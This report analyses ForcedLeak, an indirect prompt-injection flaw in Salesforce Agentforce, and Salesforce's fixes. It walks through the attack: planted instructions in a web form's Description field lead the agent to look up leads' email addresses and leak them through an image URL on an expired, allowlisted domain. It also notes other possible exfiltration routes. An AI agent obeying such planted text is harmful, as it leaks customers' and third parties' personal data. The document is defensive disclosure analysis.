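# Salesforce's response to the ForcedLeak report and its Trusted URLs fix

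## What Noma reported and how the disclosure unfolded

Salesforce is an American software company best known for customer relationship management (CRM) software, a hosted database where a business keeps records of its customers, sales leads and deals. Its Agentforce platform lets businesses set up AI agents that read those records and act on them for work in sales, marketing and commerce. The agents complete multi-step tasks without constant human intervention, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

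In July 2025 researchers at Noma Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection for AI agents, found a way to make an Agentforce agent send CRM data to an outside server. They named the flaw ForcedLeak. Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, presented it to The Hacker News (2025) and other outlets that September. Noma had raised $100 million earlier in the year, as Martin (2025) noted in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, an article for the trade site Salesforce Ben. Noma also has a commercial interest in the flaw, and its write-up closes by inviting readers to get in touch about its products. Most of what outsiders know about ForcedLeak, including most of the dates, comes from that write-up, so any independent confirmation is useful.

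### The attack in outline

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single sequence of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the AI system. In indirect prompt injection, which Noma used, the attacker hides the instructions in data that a legitimate user later asks the system about, so the attacker needs no account and never interacts with the agent directly.

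Noma's hiding place was Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that turns a public web form into a lead record in the CRM. Companies use such forms on their websites and at trade shows, and whatever a visitor types goes into the database. The attack then ran like this:

1. The attacker fills in the form and puts instructions in its Description field.
2. Later, an employee asks an Agentforce agent to deal with that lead.
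3. The agent reads the record and follows the planted instructions along with the employee's.
4. It looks up information about the company's leads in the CRM.
5. It writes that information into the web address of an image and places the image in its answer. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the data to the attacker's server.

The last step sends data out by loading an image, which is easy to miss because people think of images as only coming in. To load an image, a browser sends a request to the server that hosts it, and the address in that request can contain almost any text. The server's log records that text whether or not the server returns an image.

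The planted text in Noma's demonstration mixed harmless questions with a request for the leads' email addresses, and ended by asking for the image. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's whole write-up on a security forum, describes how the researchers developed the attack. They first asked the agent an elementary question unrelated to sales, and its answer showed them that it would take on requests outside its job. They then compared the form's fields. The fields for names, company and email address hold between 40 and 80 characters, too few for a set of instructions, while Description holds 42,000. Finally, they needed a way to send the data out, because Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a rule that tells the browser which domains a page may load images from, would have blocked an unknown server. They found an approved domain whose registration had lapsed and bought it for $5.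 Noma considers the theft impossible without that step.

In *ForcedLeak*, the software developer Simon Willison describes the flaw as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an AI system can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. Agentforce met these conditions through the CRM, the web form and the image request, respectively. Removing any one of them would stop this attack, even if the model remained just as susceptible to malicious instructions.

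Noma's demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but it provides much less evidence of how often the attack would have succeeded against a real company. In the test, the employee asked the agent to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. An employee could plausibly ask for this, but the wording also makes the agent more likely to treat the lead's text as a list of things to do. Noma calls this wording the "final optimized" version. It reports no success rate, and no results for a blander request such as a summary of the lead.

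Noma also extracted less than it thinks an attacker could have. Its demonstration targeted email addresses. The write-up also lists sales pipeline data, internal communications and years of customer history as exposed, and raises the possibility of an attacker moving into connected business systems. These further risks are Noma's projections. They are reasonable concerns about an agent with broad access to a CRM, though how far they applied to a given company would depend on what its agent could reach. The demonstrated leak is serious in itself, because a company's list of leads is commercially valuable and contains other people's personal details.

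### From report to publication

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since Noma's report |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Noma reports the flaw to Salesforce | 0 |
| 31 July | Salesforce acknowledges the report | 3 |
| 8 September | Salesforce starts enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of approved web addresses, on agent output | 42 |
| 25 September | Noma publishes its findings | 59 |

Noma went public 17 days after the enforcement date. This is the usual order in coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the vendor privately and withholds the details until a fix is in place.

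Three of the four dates appear in every version of the timeline. The fourth, 8 September, is missing from Nytro's copy of the write-up. Martin gives it, and so does Paganini (2025) in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, whose list otherwise matches Noma's wording line for line. Paganini also quotes a closing sentence from Noma that Nytro's copy lacks. It looks as though Noma's page went through two versions, one of them with the extra date.

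ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also gives all four dates, but it cites Paganini's article as its source and so adds no independent confirmation. The Hacker News offers better support by quoting a Salesforce alert from earlier that September, in which the company announced that Agentforce's underlying services "will enforce the Trusted URL allowlist". The alert is consistent with the 8 September date but doesn't confirm the exact day.

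Noma confirms that Salesforce recovered the lapsed domain but doesn't say when. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that both repairs were in place by 8 September, so the domain may have been recovered earlier. The security vendor Nudge Security dates the recovery to 8 September, perhaps only because that was the one repair date available. If Salesforce recovered the domain in the first days of August, it closed the route Noma had demonstrated within a week or so, but if it did so in September, that route stayed open for six weeks. In the August case, the 42 days measure only how long the wider fix took.

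Salesforce made two other changes against prompt injection after receiving Noma's report. Its public *Security Advisories* list has entries for 14 and 25 August on human-in-the-loop confirmation, which requires a person to approve an agent's action before it runs. The first covered two actions that update contact details, and the second covered eight more, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce called both measures proactive and did not mention Noma, so the timing may be a coincidence. Neither would obviously have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only had to look up records and write an answer.

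Beside the acknowledgement date in its timeline, Noma wrote that Salesforce Security "does not provide timelines for the fix". In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, however, Salesforce commits to using "reasonable efforts" to give anyone who reports a flaw an estimated time frame for dealing with it. An earlier version, the *Vulnerability Reporting Policy*, was online by September 2024 and contains the same wording. "Reasonable efforts" is a weak commitment, and a company may have good reasons not to guess at a date for a problem as unsettled as prompt injection. Still, Noma worded its remark as a description of general practice, and if that description is right, the practice falls short of the policy.

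### The severity score and the missing CVE number

Nearly all the coverage calls ForcedLeak critical and gives it a score of 9.4 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and counts 9.0 and above as critical. Noma assigned the score itself, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit*. According to Hackread, the score was initially 9.1 and later rose to 9.4. The change makes no practical difference, since both scores are critical.

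A CVSS score combines several smaller judgements, such as how difficult the attack is and whether a victim has to do something before it works. Noma's write-up gives only the overall score, so readers can't tell how much weight Noma gave to the fact that this attack required an employee to do something. The score is best taken as an informed estimate by the party that found the flaw.

Security teams usually track publicly known flaws by their numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Neither Noma's write-up nor Salesforce's press statement includes a CVE number for ForcedLeak or a reason for its absence. EchoLeak, an earlier data-theft flaw in a Microsoft AI product, received a number. Itay Ravia, whose team at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak uses the same basic techniques.

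The absence of a CVE number can't be justified solely by Agentforce being a cloud service, where the vendor repairs its own servers and customers have no software to update. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), in force since May of that year, bars the organisations that assign the numbers from deciding on the type of technology alone, and names both cloud and artificial intelligence as examples. It also provides a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services.

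Salesforce can assign CVE numbers itself, without anyone's permission. *What is the Salesforce CNA?*, a tally by RadicalNotion.AI, counts 44 records that the company has published since 2019. Salesforce's advisory of 10 June 2025 lists five CVE numbers for flaws in OmniStudio, a set of tools that runs on its platform. The tally has no entry for ForcedLeak up to 2 October.

Salesforce probably did not break the rules. They say an organisation with this authority "should" assign a number when a flaw could cause significant harm or when outsiders need to act on it, and ForcedLeak seems to meet both conditions. But the programme uses "should" for recommendations, and its rules leave a good deal to judgement. If a vendor declines to number a flaw that is already public, or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising body has to decide whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, direct someone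 else to assign the number. Noma's write-up does not mention a request under this procedure.

### What Salesforce told the press

Salesforce gave reporters a prepared two-sentence statement, which Martin, Hackread and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* all printed in full. The company acknowledged Noma's report and said it had released patches that stop Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. It also called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" and promised to keep investing in security controls and working with researchers.

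The statement doesn't dispute anything in Noma's account. It gives no dates, doesn't mention the lapsed domain, and doesn't say how many customers had the vulnerable combination of Agentforce and Web-to-Lead enabled. Most importantly for those customers, it doesn't say whether anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

Salesforce has said more about whether flaws were exploited in other cases. On 16 June 2025, after press reports about a different security issue, it wrote in its advisories that it had "not identified any evidence of exploitation". The lack of a similar sentence about ForcedLeak isn't evidence that somebody abused it, because the company may not have finished looking or may have had no logs that could settle the matter. Noma describes only its own demonstration and the damage that an attack could cause.

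Once Noma owned the expired domain, nobody else could use it to receive stolen data, so an earlier attacker using that route would have had to register it first. Noma doesn't say when the domain lapsed or when it bought it, so the length of this earlier window is unknown. Planted text can also sit in a lead record for months until an employee asks about it. Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for entries that read like instructions, which could reveal an attempt whether or not any data had left.

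## How the two repairs work

ForcedLeak needed a server that the attacker controlled and the employee's browser was allowed to contact. For the first repair, Salesforce took back the domain Noma had used for this. The second removes web addresses from an agent's answer unless they are on an approved list. Both repairs take effect only after the agent has read the planted text and collected the data.

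### The expired domain

Salesforce sends its Content Security Policy (CSP) to the browser as a line of text with each page. The policy has a separate list of approved domains for each type of content. Salesforce's developer documentation page *Manage Trusted URLs* gives the types that customers can control, including fonts, style sheets, video and images. The browser checks the server name of each image on a page against the image list, called img-src, and sends no request if nothing matches.

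The browser compares only server names, and it does so strictly. The developer reference site *Content Security Policy (CSP)* gives the example of a page on example.com whose policy allows content only from the page's own server. The browser will refuse to load a logo from images.example.com, even though the same company presumably owns both, because it doesn't look up who owns a domain. With a list like Salesforce's, it also ignores whatever follows the server name, which is where Noma put the stolen data.

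Nytro's copy of Noma's write-up reproduces the image list that Agentforce pages were using. It has 22 domain entries, most of them apparently for Salesforce or Slack, the messaging service that Salesforce owns. One entry was my-salesforce-cms.com with a wildcard in front, so any prefix would pass. A domain's owner can create any number of prefixes, and Noma used "cdn", a common name for a server that delivers images.

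A domain's owner pays a registrar for a fixed period, and if nobody renews, the name eventually goes back on sale. A CSP has no link to registration records, so my-salesforce-cms.com stayed on Salesforce's list of trusted image servers after its registration lapsed and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then applied the policy correctly by allowing images from that domain. A site can have browsers report the images they block, according to CentralCSP, a service that collects such reports, but an image from an approved domain would not have triggered a report.

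Customers would have had difficulty noticing the mistake. Their administrators can add domains to the policy, but Salesforce also adds domains that don't appear among the customer's entries. The Slack development addresses on Noma's list suggest that Salesforce wrote most or all of it. Salesforce's *CspTrustedSite*, a 2026 reference page, describes the same arrangement and says that the company regularly updates its built-in entries "based on the latest requirements". This seems to mean that Salesforce updates the list as its products change, and it doesn't commit the company to checking whether each domain still belongs to the company it meant to trust.

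Recovering the domain closed Noma's route, because any request to the domain would now go to a server Salesforce chooses. The route stays closed as long as Salesforce either keeps renewing the domain or keeps it off the allowlist. Willison writes that Salesforce first audited and corrected the policy, but Noma mentions only the recovery.

The difference matters because two other entries on the list allowed images from any address under amazonaws.com, which belongs to Amazon's cloud business, and cloudinary.com, which belongs to an image-hosting company. Anyone can open an account with either company and get an address there, so an attacker might not have needed an expired domain. Noma doesn't report trying this and describes its domain purchase as essential, so some other obstacle may have prevented it. Still, Salesforce's list was far looser than CentralCSP recommends, which is to allow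 only the specific image hosts a site uses.

### The check on the agent's answer

For the second repair, Salesforce reused Trusted URLs, the settings page where administrators add domains to the CSP (formerly called CSP Trusted Sites). In September 2025, Salesforce began checking the URLs in agents' answers against that list of domains.

PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, an analysis by a company that sells assessments of AI vendors, describes how this works in Agentforce Chat, the chat window inside the Salesforce web app:

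1. The model writes its answer, which may contain links, images or HTML, the code that lays out web pages.
2. Before the answer appears on screen, Salesforce's software looks for web addresses in it, including any inside image tags or styling code.
3. The software compares each address with the approved ones. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that standard Salesforce addresses pass by default and that an administrator has to add any others.
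4. An approved address stays in the answer. The software replaces any other with the text `[URL_REDACTED]`.
5. The browser displays what is left. If the address belonged to an image, the browser now has no server to contact and sends no request.

The redaction check and the CSP check share a settings page but happen at different points. Redaction applies only to what the agent wrote, and it happens before the browser has anything to load. The browser then carries out the CSP check on everything on the page, whether an agent or a Salesforce programmer put it there. Salesforce's documentation warns that some browsers don't enforce CSP.

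Redaction also covers more kinds of address than the img-src list, which has no effect on ordinary links because clicking one opens a new page instead of loading content into the current one. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent display a "log in again" link to a fake login page. Redaction removes the link, so the employee can't click it. PromptArmor adds that drawing a false login screen over the chat window will fail for a similar reason, since the screen has to load material from the attacker's server.

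For each domain on the Trusted URLs page, an administrator can choose which types of content the browser may load. For example, a company that wants its agent to link to a supplier's help pages can approve the supplier's domain but switch images off. The agent can then show the link, but the browser won't load images from that site. PromptArmor recommends this setting unless the company really needs the images. However, Salesforce switches the image permission on by default, so an administrator who adds a domain just for its links also allows images from it unless they untick the box. According to TechNadu, approval applies throughout the customer's Salesforce system, not just to agents.

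All of this depends on the list containing only domains that deserve trust, and even a reputable domain can host content from strangers. Agentforce Coworker, a product in beta testing, redacts URLs by default, and Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives docs.google.com as an example of a domain to approve. A company that keeps its files in Google Drive has an obvious reason to approve it, but anyone with a Google account can publish documents and forms there. PromptArmor warns against wildcard entries that let in sites with user-generated content for a similar reason.

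A customer's list can also become outdated, as Salesforce's did. If a company approves a supplier's domain and the supplier lets it lapse, the domain stays approved for whoever registers it next. Noma wrote that Salesforce had introduced Trusted URLs enforcement "to ensure its trusted domains are appropriately maintained". That seems inaccurate, because the check PromptArmor describes would not detect that a listed domain had changed hands.

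### One image address, before and after

Suppose the planted text has led an agent to look up a lead whose email address is alice@example.com. The agent then writes an image address with the server name cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com, the file name c.png, and a value called n set to Alice's email address. Noma's planted text also included an instruction to write any space as "%20", the standard code for a space in a web address, so that a longer answer would arrive intact.

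| Stage | Before the repairs | Domain recovered | Both repairs in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys the planted text and writes the address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce checks the answer before display | No | No | Yes, and puts `[URL_REDACTED]` in place of an unapproved address |
| Browser compares the image's server with the CSP | The server passes | The server passes if its entry is still on the list | The browser has no address to compare |
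| Destination of the request | Attacker's server | A server of Salesforce's choosing, if the browser sends it | None |
| Attacker receives Alice's email address | Yes | No | No |

Recovering the domain is enough to keep Alice's email address from the attacker. The browser might still send the address, but it would go to a domain Salesforce controls. If Salesforce had also deleted the entry from its policy, the browser would have blocked the request.

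An attacker could instead rent a server under amazonaws.com and put its name in the planted text. Recovering my-salesforce-cms.com would not stop this attack, and the browser would let the request through unless Salesforce had also tightened its image list. Redaction would remove the address, provided that the customer had not approved that domain and that Salesforce does not treat it as approved by default. The main advantage of this second repair is that it can block servers nobody at Salesforce has thought about, whereas recovering a domain deals with one server at a time.

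### Whether the allowlist alone would have stopped ForcedLeak

The table's last column assumes that the redaction software would treat my-salesforce-cms.com as unapproved. It might not, because standard Salesforce addresses pass by default and this address looks like one.

TechNadu describes the addresses that pass the check as "standard Salesforce org URLs". An "org" is Salesforce's term for one customer's own copy of the system, so the phrase most naturally refers to the addresses that a customer's employees use to reach their own system. If so, the expired domain would probably have failed the check, and the allowlist would have stopped ForcedLeak even while Noma still held the domain. According to Salesforce's documentation, the built-in CSP entries are not trusted URLs, which gives this reading some support.

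On the other hand, Salesforce must keep some list of standard addresses, and it may have drawn that list from the same source as its CSP. The name my-salesforce-cms.com, with a wildcard in front, would fit a service that gave each customer its own address. If the default list included that domain, the software would have left the image address in the answer, and the browser would have sent the data to Noma.

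The first reading seems somewhat more likely to me, but my only evidence is that Salesforce's documentation keeps the two kinds of entry separate. The documentation doesn't list the default addresses, and Noma doesn't report testing the new check against the domain while Noma still owned it. The answer makes no practical difference for ForcedLeak, because Salesforce also recovered the domain, but it would matter if another built-in domain lapsed.

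### Blocking the leak without blocking the injection

In the alert that The Hacker News quoted, Salesforce called the allowlist a "defense-in-depth control" that works "after a successful prompt injection". Defence in depth means layering protections so that one failure doesn't expose everything. The description is accurate, and by using it Salesforce concedes that an attacker may still take control of what the agent does. The agent still reads whatever strangers type into a web form, and neither repair makes it better at distinguishing that text from instructions given by the company that deployed it.

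Checking outbound addresses against a list is still worthwhile because software can do it exactly, and an attacker can't change the result by rewording the prompt. Detecting an injection is much harder, because the attacker can phrase the same request in many ways and legitimate customer messages also contain requests. Salesforce offers a detector, which PromptArmor describes as still in beta. It also offers data masking, which replaces sensitive details such as names and email addresses with placeholders before the text reaches the model. A model that has only seen a placeholder can't write the real email address into a link, even if it follows the attacker's instructions.

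The disadvantage is that data can leave by many routes, and each must be blocked separately. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records a later leak from Agentforce through public forms, and Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports one that got past the redaction.

An injection can also do damage without sending anything to an outside server. It can make the agent give an employee a false answer, or change a record if the agent has a tool for that. In an article on context engineering, the work of choosing what information to give a model, Salesforce writes more generally that without strong protection, "every piece of data injected into the context window is a potential vulnerability". The context window is the text the model is given when it answers, and in ForcedLeak it included the lead's Description field.

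It is less clear how far the allowlist applies to an agent's tools, the functions it uses to send emails, update records or contact other services. Salesforce promised in its alert that no malicious links would be "called or generated", and "called" could cover a tool that contacts an outside server. PromptArmor describes only what appears in the chat window, and says that tools need other defences, such as a person's approval. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a page by Adversa AI, which sells AI security testing, also describes the allowlist as a limit on displayed output.

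Adversa AI also says that agents that customers build can send emails and contact outside services without anyone's approval, unless the customer has required confirmation for each such action. Citing independent testing, it reports that data could still be leaked by email after Salesforce's patch. The confirmations that Salesforce introduced in August 2025 covered its own standard actions, and it recommended that customers add confirmations to custom ones. If a planted instruction tells an agent without these confirmations to email its list of leads to a stranger, the message needs no image or link, so the software has no web address to redact.

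## What customers were told and what they had to do

In August 2025, Salesforce announced two security changes affecting the actions its agents take, and in September it announced a third affecting the web addresses they write. Salesforce made all three changes itself, but the September change could break a working agent unless an administrator prepared for it.

### The August confirmations

The human-in-the-loop confirmations of August 2025 work through a setting on each action called `isConfirmationRequired`. On 14 August, Salesforce announced that it was requiring confirmation for `UpdateCustomerContact` and `UpdateVerifiedContact`. On 25 August it added eight more actions:

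- `CreateCase`, `CreateCaseEnhancedData` and `AddCaseComment`, which deal with support cases
- `CancelOrder`, `FinalizeNewDeliveryTime` and `FinalizeReservation`
- `ResetPassword` and `ResetSecurePassword`

Salesforce warned that "Service Agents", which answer questions from a company's own customers, would ask for confirmation more often. Presumably the customer in the chat is the one who confirms. This is a useful defence against planted text, since most people would refuse a password reset they hadn't asked for, but it helps much less if the person in the chat is the attacker.

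The second advisory was unclear about which actions it covered. Salesforce wrote that it was applying the measure to "all Agentforce Standard actions", meaning the ones it supplies, but named only eight. A company using any other standard action would have had to check the setting itself. Only the company could decide which of the actions it had built itself were sensitive enough to need confirmation.

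### When the Trusted URLs notice appeared

Salesforce began enforcing the allowlist on Monday 8 September, and it is unclear whether customers had any warning. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) dates the alert only to "earlier this month". TechNadu reports in an undated article that Salesforce published its notice "last week".

TechNadu also wrote in its article on the notice that it had covered ForcedLeak "on Friday". That seems to refer to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025), which is dated Thursday, 25 September. If so, the article on the notice came out at the end of September or the start of October. "Last week" would then put Salesforce's notice in the second half of September, at least a week after enforcement began.

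An earlier date for the notice is more likely, because in the passage The Hacker News quotes, Salesforce wrote that its services "will enforce" the allowlist, and the future tense would be odd if enforcement had already begun. Salesforce may have updated or reposted the notice when Noma went public, which would explain TechNadu's date.

Even on the earlier date, an alert issued in September but before the 8th gave American customers at most four working days' notice, because 1 September was a public holiday. Salesforce may have told some customers sooner by another route, but neither news report mentions this.

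Salesforce had known about the vulnerability since 28 July and could have given customers more notice. Short notice can be reasonable, because a long public warning can alert attackers to a vulnerability that is still open. But Salesforce could have asked customers in August to list the domains their agents used without explaining why, much as it announced the confirmation changes without describing a particular attack.

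Salesforce's public list of security advisories was an obvious place for the notice, since it includes both August changes. As of July 2026, the list had no entry for ForcedLeak or the allowlist, and no entries at all between 28 August and 2 October 2025. Salesforce may still have told customers directly. Another entry on the list records an email to administrators of Tableau, its data visualisation software, about flaws in that product. But an administrator who checked the list to find out why links had disappeared would have found no explanation.

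### Finding the domains and adding them

TechNadu gives the fullest account of what could stop working. Agents' answers would lose any unapproved address, including those of images on outside domains and links to another company's documentation. Administrators therefore had to review what their agents did and add the domains of any outside systems the agents referred to, such as feedback forms and knowledge bases, to the Trusted URLs list.

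Identifying all of those domains is difficult. An administrator can find some by reading an agent's instructions, but the agent also picks up links from the articles and records it reads, and these appear only when someone asks a question that brings them up. A missing domain is also easy to overlook, because the user still gets an answer, with a placeholder where the link should be. Some administrators probably learned about a missing domain from a complaint.

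According to TechNadu, a company could also approve addresses through "agent-specific instructions". TechNadu doesn't explain whether these approvals apply to only one agent, which would be safer than a general approval. The steps it gives are for the Trusted URLs page.

A person needs two permissions to change that page, Customize Application and Modify All Data. The second covers the company's records in general, so a cautious company gives it to few people. Whoever maintains an agent may have to ask someone else to add a domain.

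The administrator enters a name and an address, then chooses which CSP directives apply, one for each type of content. Salesforce's documentation lists six:

| Directive | What pages may load from the domain |
|---|---|
| `img-src` | Images (on by default) |
| `font-src` | Fonts |
| `style-src` | Style sheets |
| `media-src` | Audio and video |
| `frame-src` | Another web page shown inside the current one |
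| `connect-src` | Data that scripts on the page request |

TechNadu advises selecting `img-src` if the agent produces images from the domain. An agent that only needs to show a link doesn't need any of the six CSP directives. However, according to the version of the documentation that describes these settings, Salesforce won't save an entry without at least one CSP directive or browser permission, such as access to the camera. An administrator who follows PromptArmor's advice to switch images off must therefore allow another directive or a browser permission. The form has no option for links alone, presumably because Salesforce designed it for loading content and only later used it to check what agents write.

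Salesforce's instructions can also lead administrators to approve more than they need. Its steps for Agentforce Coworker don't mention directives, so anyone who follows them exactly will probably leave the image permission on.

### What else an approval allows

Approving a URL on the Trusted URLs page affects the whole organisation, including parts of Salesforce unrelated to agents.

Suppose a company approves a survey provider's domain so that its service agent can send people a feedback form. Under the default settings, that approval also lets images from the provider load on employees' ordinary Salesforce pages, on any customer portal the company has built with Experience Cloud (Salesforce's website builder), and on some of the company's custom pages. If an attacker later found a way to plant an image in the portal and could receive requests at an address on the provider's domain, the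 browser would no longer block the image. The company would have slightly weakened the browser's protection to keep its agent working under the Trusted URLs restriction.

This risk is small for a well-run domain that hosts nothing from strangers. An administrator can reduce it further by limiting the entry to one kind of page. According to Salesforce's documentation, an entry can cover all three kinds or only one, so covering two requires two entries. The documentation doesn't explain whether this choice affects the check on agents' answers, so a company would have to test its agent after narrowing an entry.

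A wildcard entry such as `*.example.com` saves work when a supplier spreads its service over many addresses, which is tempting with only a few days to prepare. But it also approves addresses that the supplier creates later. Customers with one type of Experience Cloud site have another reason to keep the list short, since Salesforce recommends keeping the header that carries the policy below 3 kilobytes. About 125 entries the length of `https://docs.google.com` would fill that space, even before counting Salesforce's built-in ones. An administrator who is unsure whether an entry is still needed can clear its Active box and check whether anything stops working.

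### Links that stayed blocked

Adding the right domains may not always have been enough. In a public forum post, one Salesforce user described an agent that used a standard Agentforce action to answer questions from the company's knowledge articles. Every link in its summaries led to a "URL_Redacted" address instead of the article. The user had already added all the relevant domains, including those for the company's sandbox, a copy of the system for testing. The user also looked for a setting to restore the links but found that the standard action's output couldn't be customised.

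The blocked links pointed to articles inside Salesforce. TechNadu says standard Salesforce addresses are approved by default, so if these links count as such addresses, they should have been allowed even without the user's additions.

The placeholder this user saw was also unusual. It was a link to an address on the company's own Salesforce site, whereas PromptArmor describes a piece of text in place of the address. The software may have put the placeholder inside a link. A browser treats a link with no server name as pointing somewhere on the current site, which would produce an address like the one in the post.

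The user may have made a mistake in the settings, or Salesforce's software may have had a fault. One post isn't enough to tell which, or how many customers had the same problem. It was still a serious problem for this user, because an agent that answers from company articles is much less useful if nobody can open the article to check the answer.

### Noma's advice

Martin reports that when Noma published its findings, it advised customers to act immediately on Salesforce's guidance about Trusted URLs, audit all their existing leads for suspicious text, check what people type into forms, and sanitise data from untrusted sources.

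Agentforce runs on Salesforce's servers and enforcement was mandatory, so customers had no patches to install, although Infosecurity Magazine presented the first recommendation as an instruction to apply them. If enforcement began on 8 September as announced, even customers who had done nothing were already getting the protection when Noma published. Customers still had to approve the domains their agents needed. Approving a domain restores missing links but slightly weakens the protection, so it is better not to rush the approvals.

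Auditing old leads was mainly a job for customers. Salesforce hosts the records and could in principle search them for Noma's wording, but a company knows much better what its genuine enquiries look like. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) suggests searching leads for image tags, odd phrasing and text that reads like instructions, then checking records of the agent's activity for outside images or links that it inserted while handling a lead. The activity records are better evidence of whether data left.

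Nudge Security recommends searching recent leads, while Noma recommends searching all of them. Noma's advice is better, because planted text can sit in a lead for months before it takes effect. Neither search is conclusive, since keywords taken from Noma's example would miss a request worded differently.

Customers and Salesforce could both have acted on the remaining two recommendations. A company can reject or shorten suspicious form entries, but it has to check them on the server that receives them, because an attacker can bypass a check on the web page by sending the data directly. A strict length limit on the Description field would be crude but helpful, since Noma's attack needed a long entry.

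Nudge Security recommends sanitising input by removing web code and references to outside content, and by blocking template markers, the symbols that tell software to fill in a value. These steps would have damaged a payload like Noma's, which relied on an image address, but they wouldn't remove an instruction written in ordinary English, such as a request to email someone a list of contacts.

Salesforce was better placed to make some of these changes for all its customers, because it supplies both the web form feature and the agent. Noma had listed poor sanitisation of form fields among the causes of the flaw, but the two fixes did not filter form input, which was left to customers.

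Infosecurity Magazine adds two measures to the list: limiting which tools an agent can use and detecting prompt injection as it happens. Customers could set some of those limits by requiring confirmation for their custom actions. They could switch on Salesforce's beta tool for detection, but PromptArmor points out that Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who enable it, which a company worried about its CRM data leaking might reasonably hesitate to accept.

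## How the response was judged and how the fix held up in 2026

Commentators in 2025 discussed whether blocking untrusted addresses was the right fix for ForcedLeak, but said little about how quickly Salesforce had made it. Two more attacks on Agentforce in 2026 tested that approach.

### How quickly Salesforce acted

Noma wrote that Salesforce acted immediately. HEAL Security's *Salesforce AI Agent Vulnerability Allows Let Attackers Exfiltration Sensitive Data* reports that the company "promptly investigated". Both descriptions fit the three days Salesforce took to acknowledge the report, but starting an investigation quickly does not show that the repair was quick. The press coverage contains almost no outside opinion on the 42 days before enforcement began.

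A Microsoft case offers a rough comparison. Capsule Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, found that text typed into a form could make an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio email customer records to an attacker, a flaw it named ShareLeak. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. If Capsule reported the flaw on the day it found it, Microsoft took 11 days to confirm it and 52 to patch it. Salesforce took 3 days to confirm ForcedLeak and 42 to fix it.

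Microsoft's 52-day repair included Christmas, and one case can't establish a normal repair time. But Salesforce's repair was more disruptive because it could break customers' agents, while CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Microsoft's customers had to do nothing. On this evidence, 42 days seems reasonable for the allowlist. The delay would be harder to defend if Salesforce also took that long to recover the expired domain, which was presumably a much smaller job.

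Salesforce's response looks slower when measured from the date the technique became public. Zenity, another company that sells security for AI agents, traces image-based leaks back to 18 June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated one against Microsoft's Bing. Zenity's Michael Bargury showed at the 2024 Black Hat security conference that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Aim Labs published EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, 47 days before Noma contacted Salesforce. This public research gave Salesforce reason to check its agents' answers for untrusted images before anyone reported a flaw in Agentforce.

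### Whether blocking addresses was enough

Some press reports overstated the scope of the fix. The Register's *Prompt injection* (2025) credited Salesforce with patches that stop agents from "retrieving CRM records and sending them to outside attackers". The allowlist doesn't stop agents from retrieving records, and it restricts only one way of sending them. Apostol was more careful, writing that the fix addressed "the immediate exfiltration risk".

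Willison (2025) gives the best argument for the kind of repair Salesforce chose. He was responding to an article in The Economist that urged AI developers to work like Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't be sure of the iron. Willison accepts the comparison for much of software but not for security, because an attacker, unlike bad iron, can look for the weakest point and keep trying until something gets through. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he writes. He argues that even a filter that catches nearly all malicious instructions isn't enough, and that the only reliable defence is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta. He considers the ability to send data out "generally the easiest" part to remove.

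A sales agent is of little use unless it can read the CRM, and it has to read what strangers write to handle new leads. Most sales agents don't need to display images from unknown servers, so Salesforce chose a sensible target for its fix. But Willison's standard requires closing every route by which data can leave, and a check on web addresses closes only some of them.

Ravia of Aim Labs was more pessimistic about the whole class of flaw, which he regards as endemic to agents that retrieve outside data. He told The Hacker News that his team had warned, when it disclosed EchoLeak, that such flaws were "not isolated to Microsoft". He didn't criticise Salesforce's handling of the report. Aim Labs belonged to a company that sold AI security, so it stood to gain if customers saw the problem as widespread, whereas Willison has no comparable product to sell.

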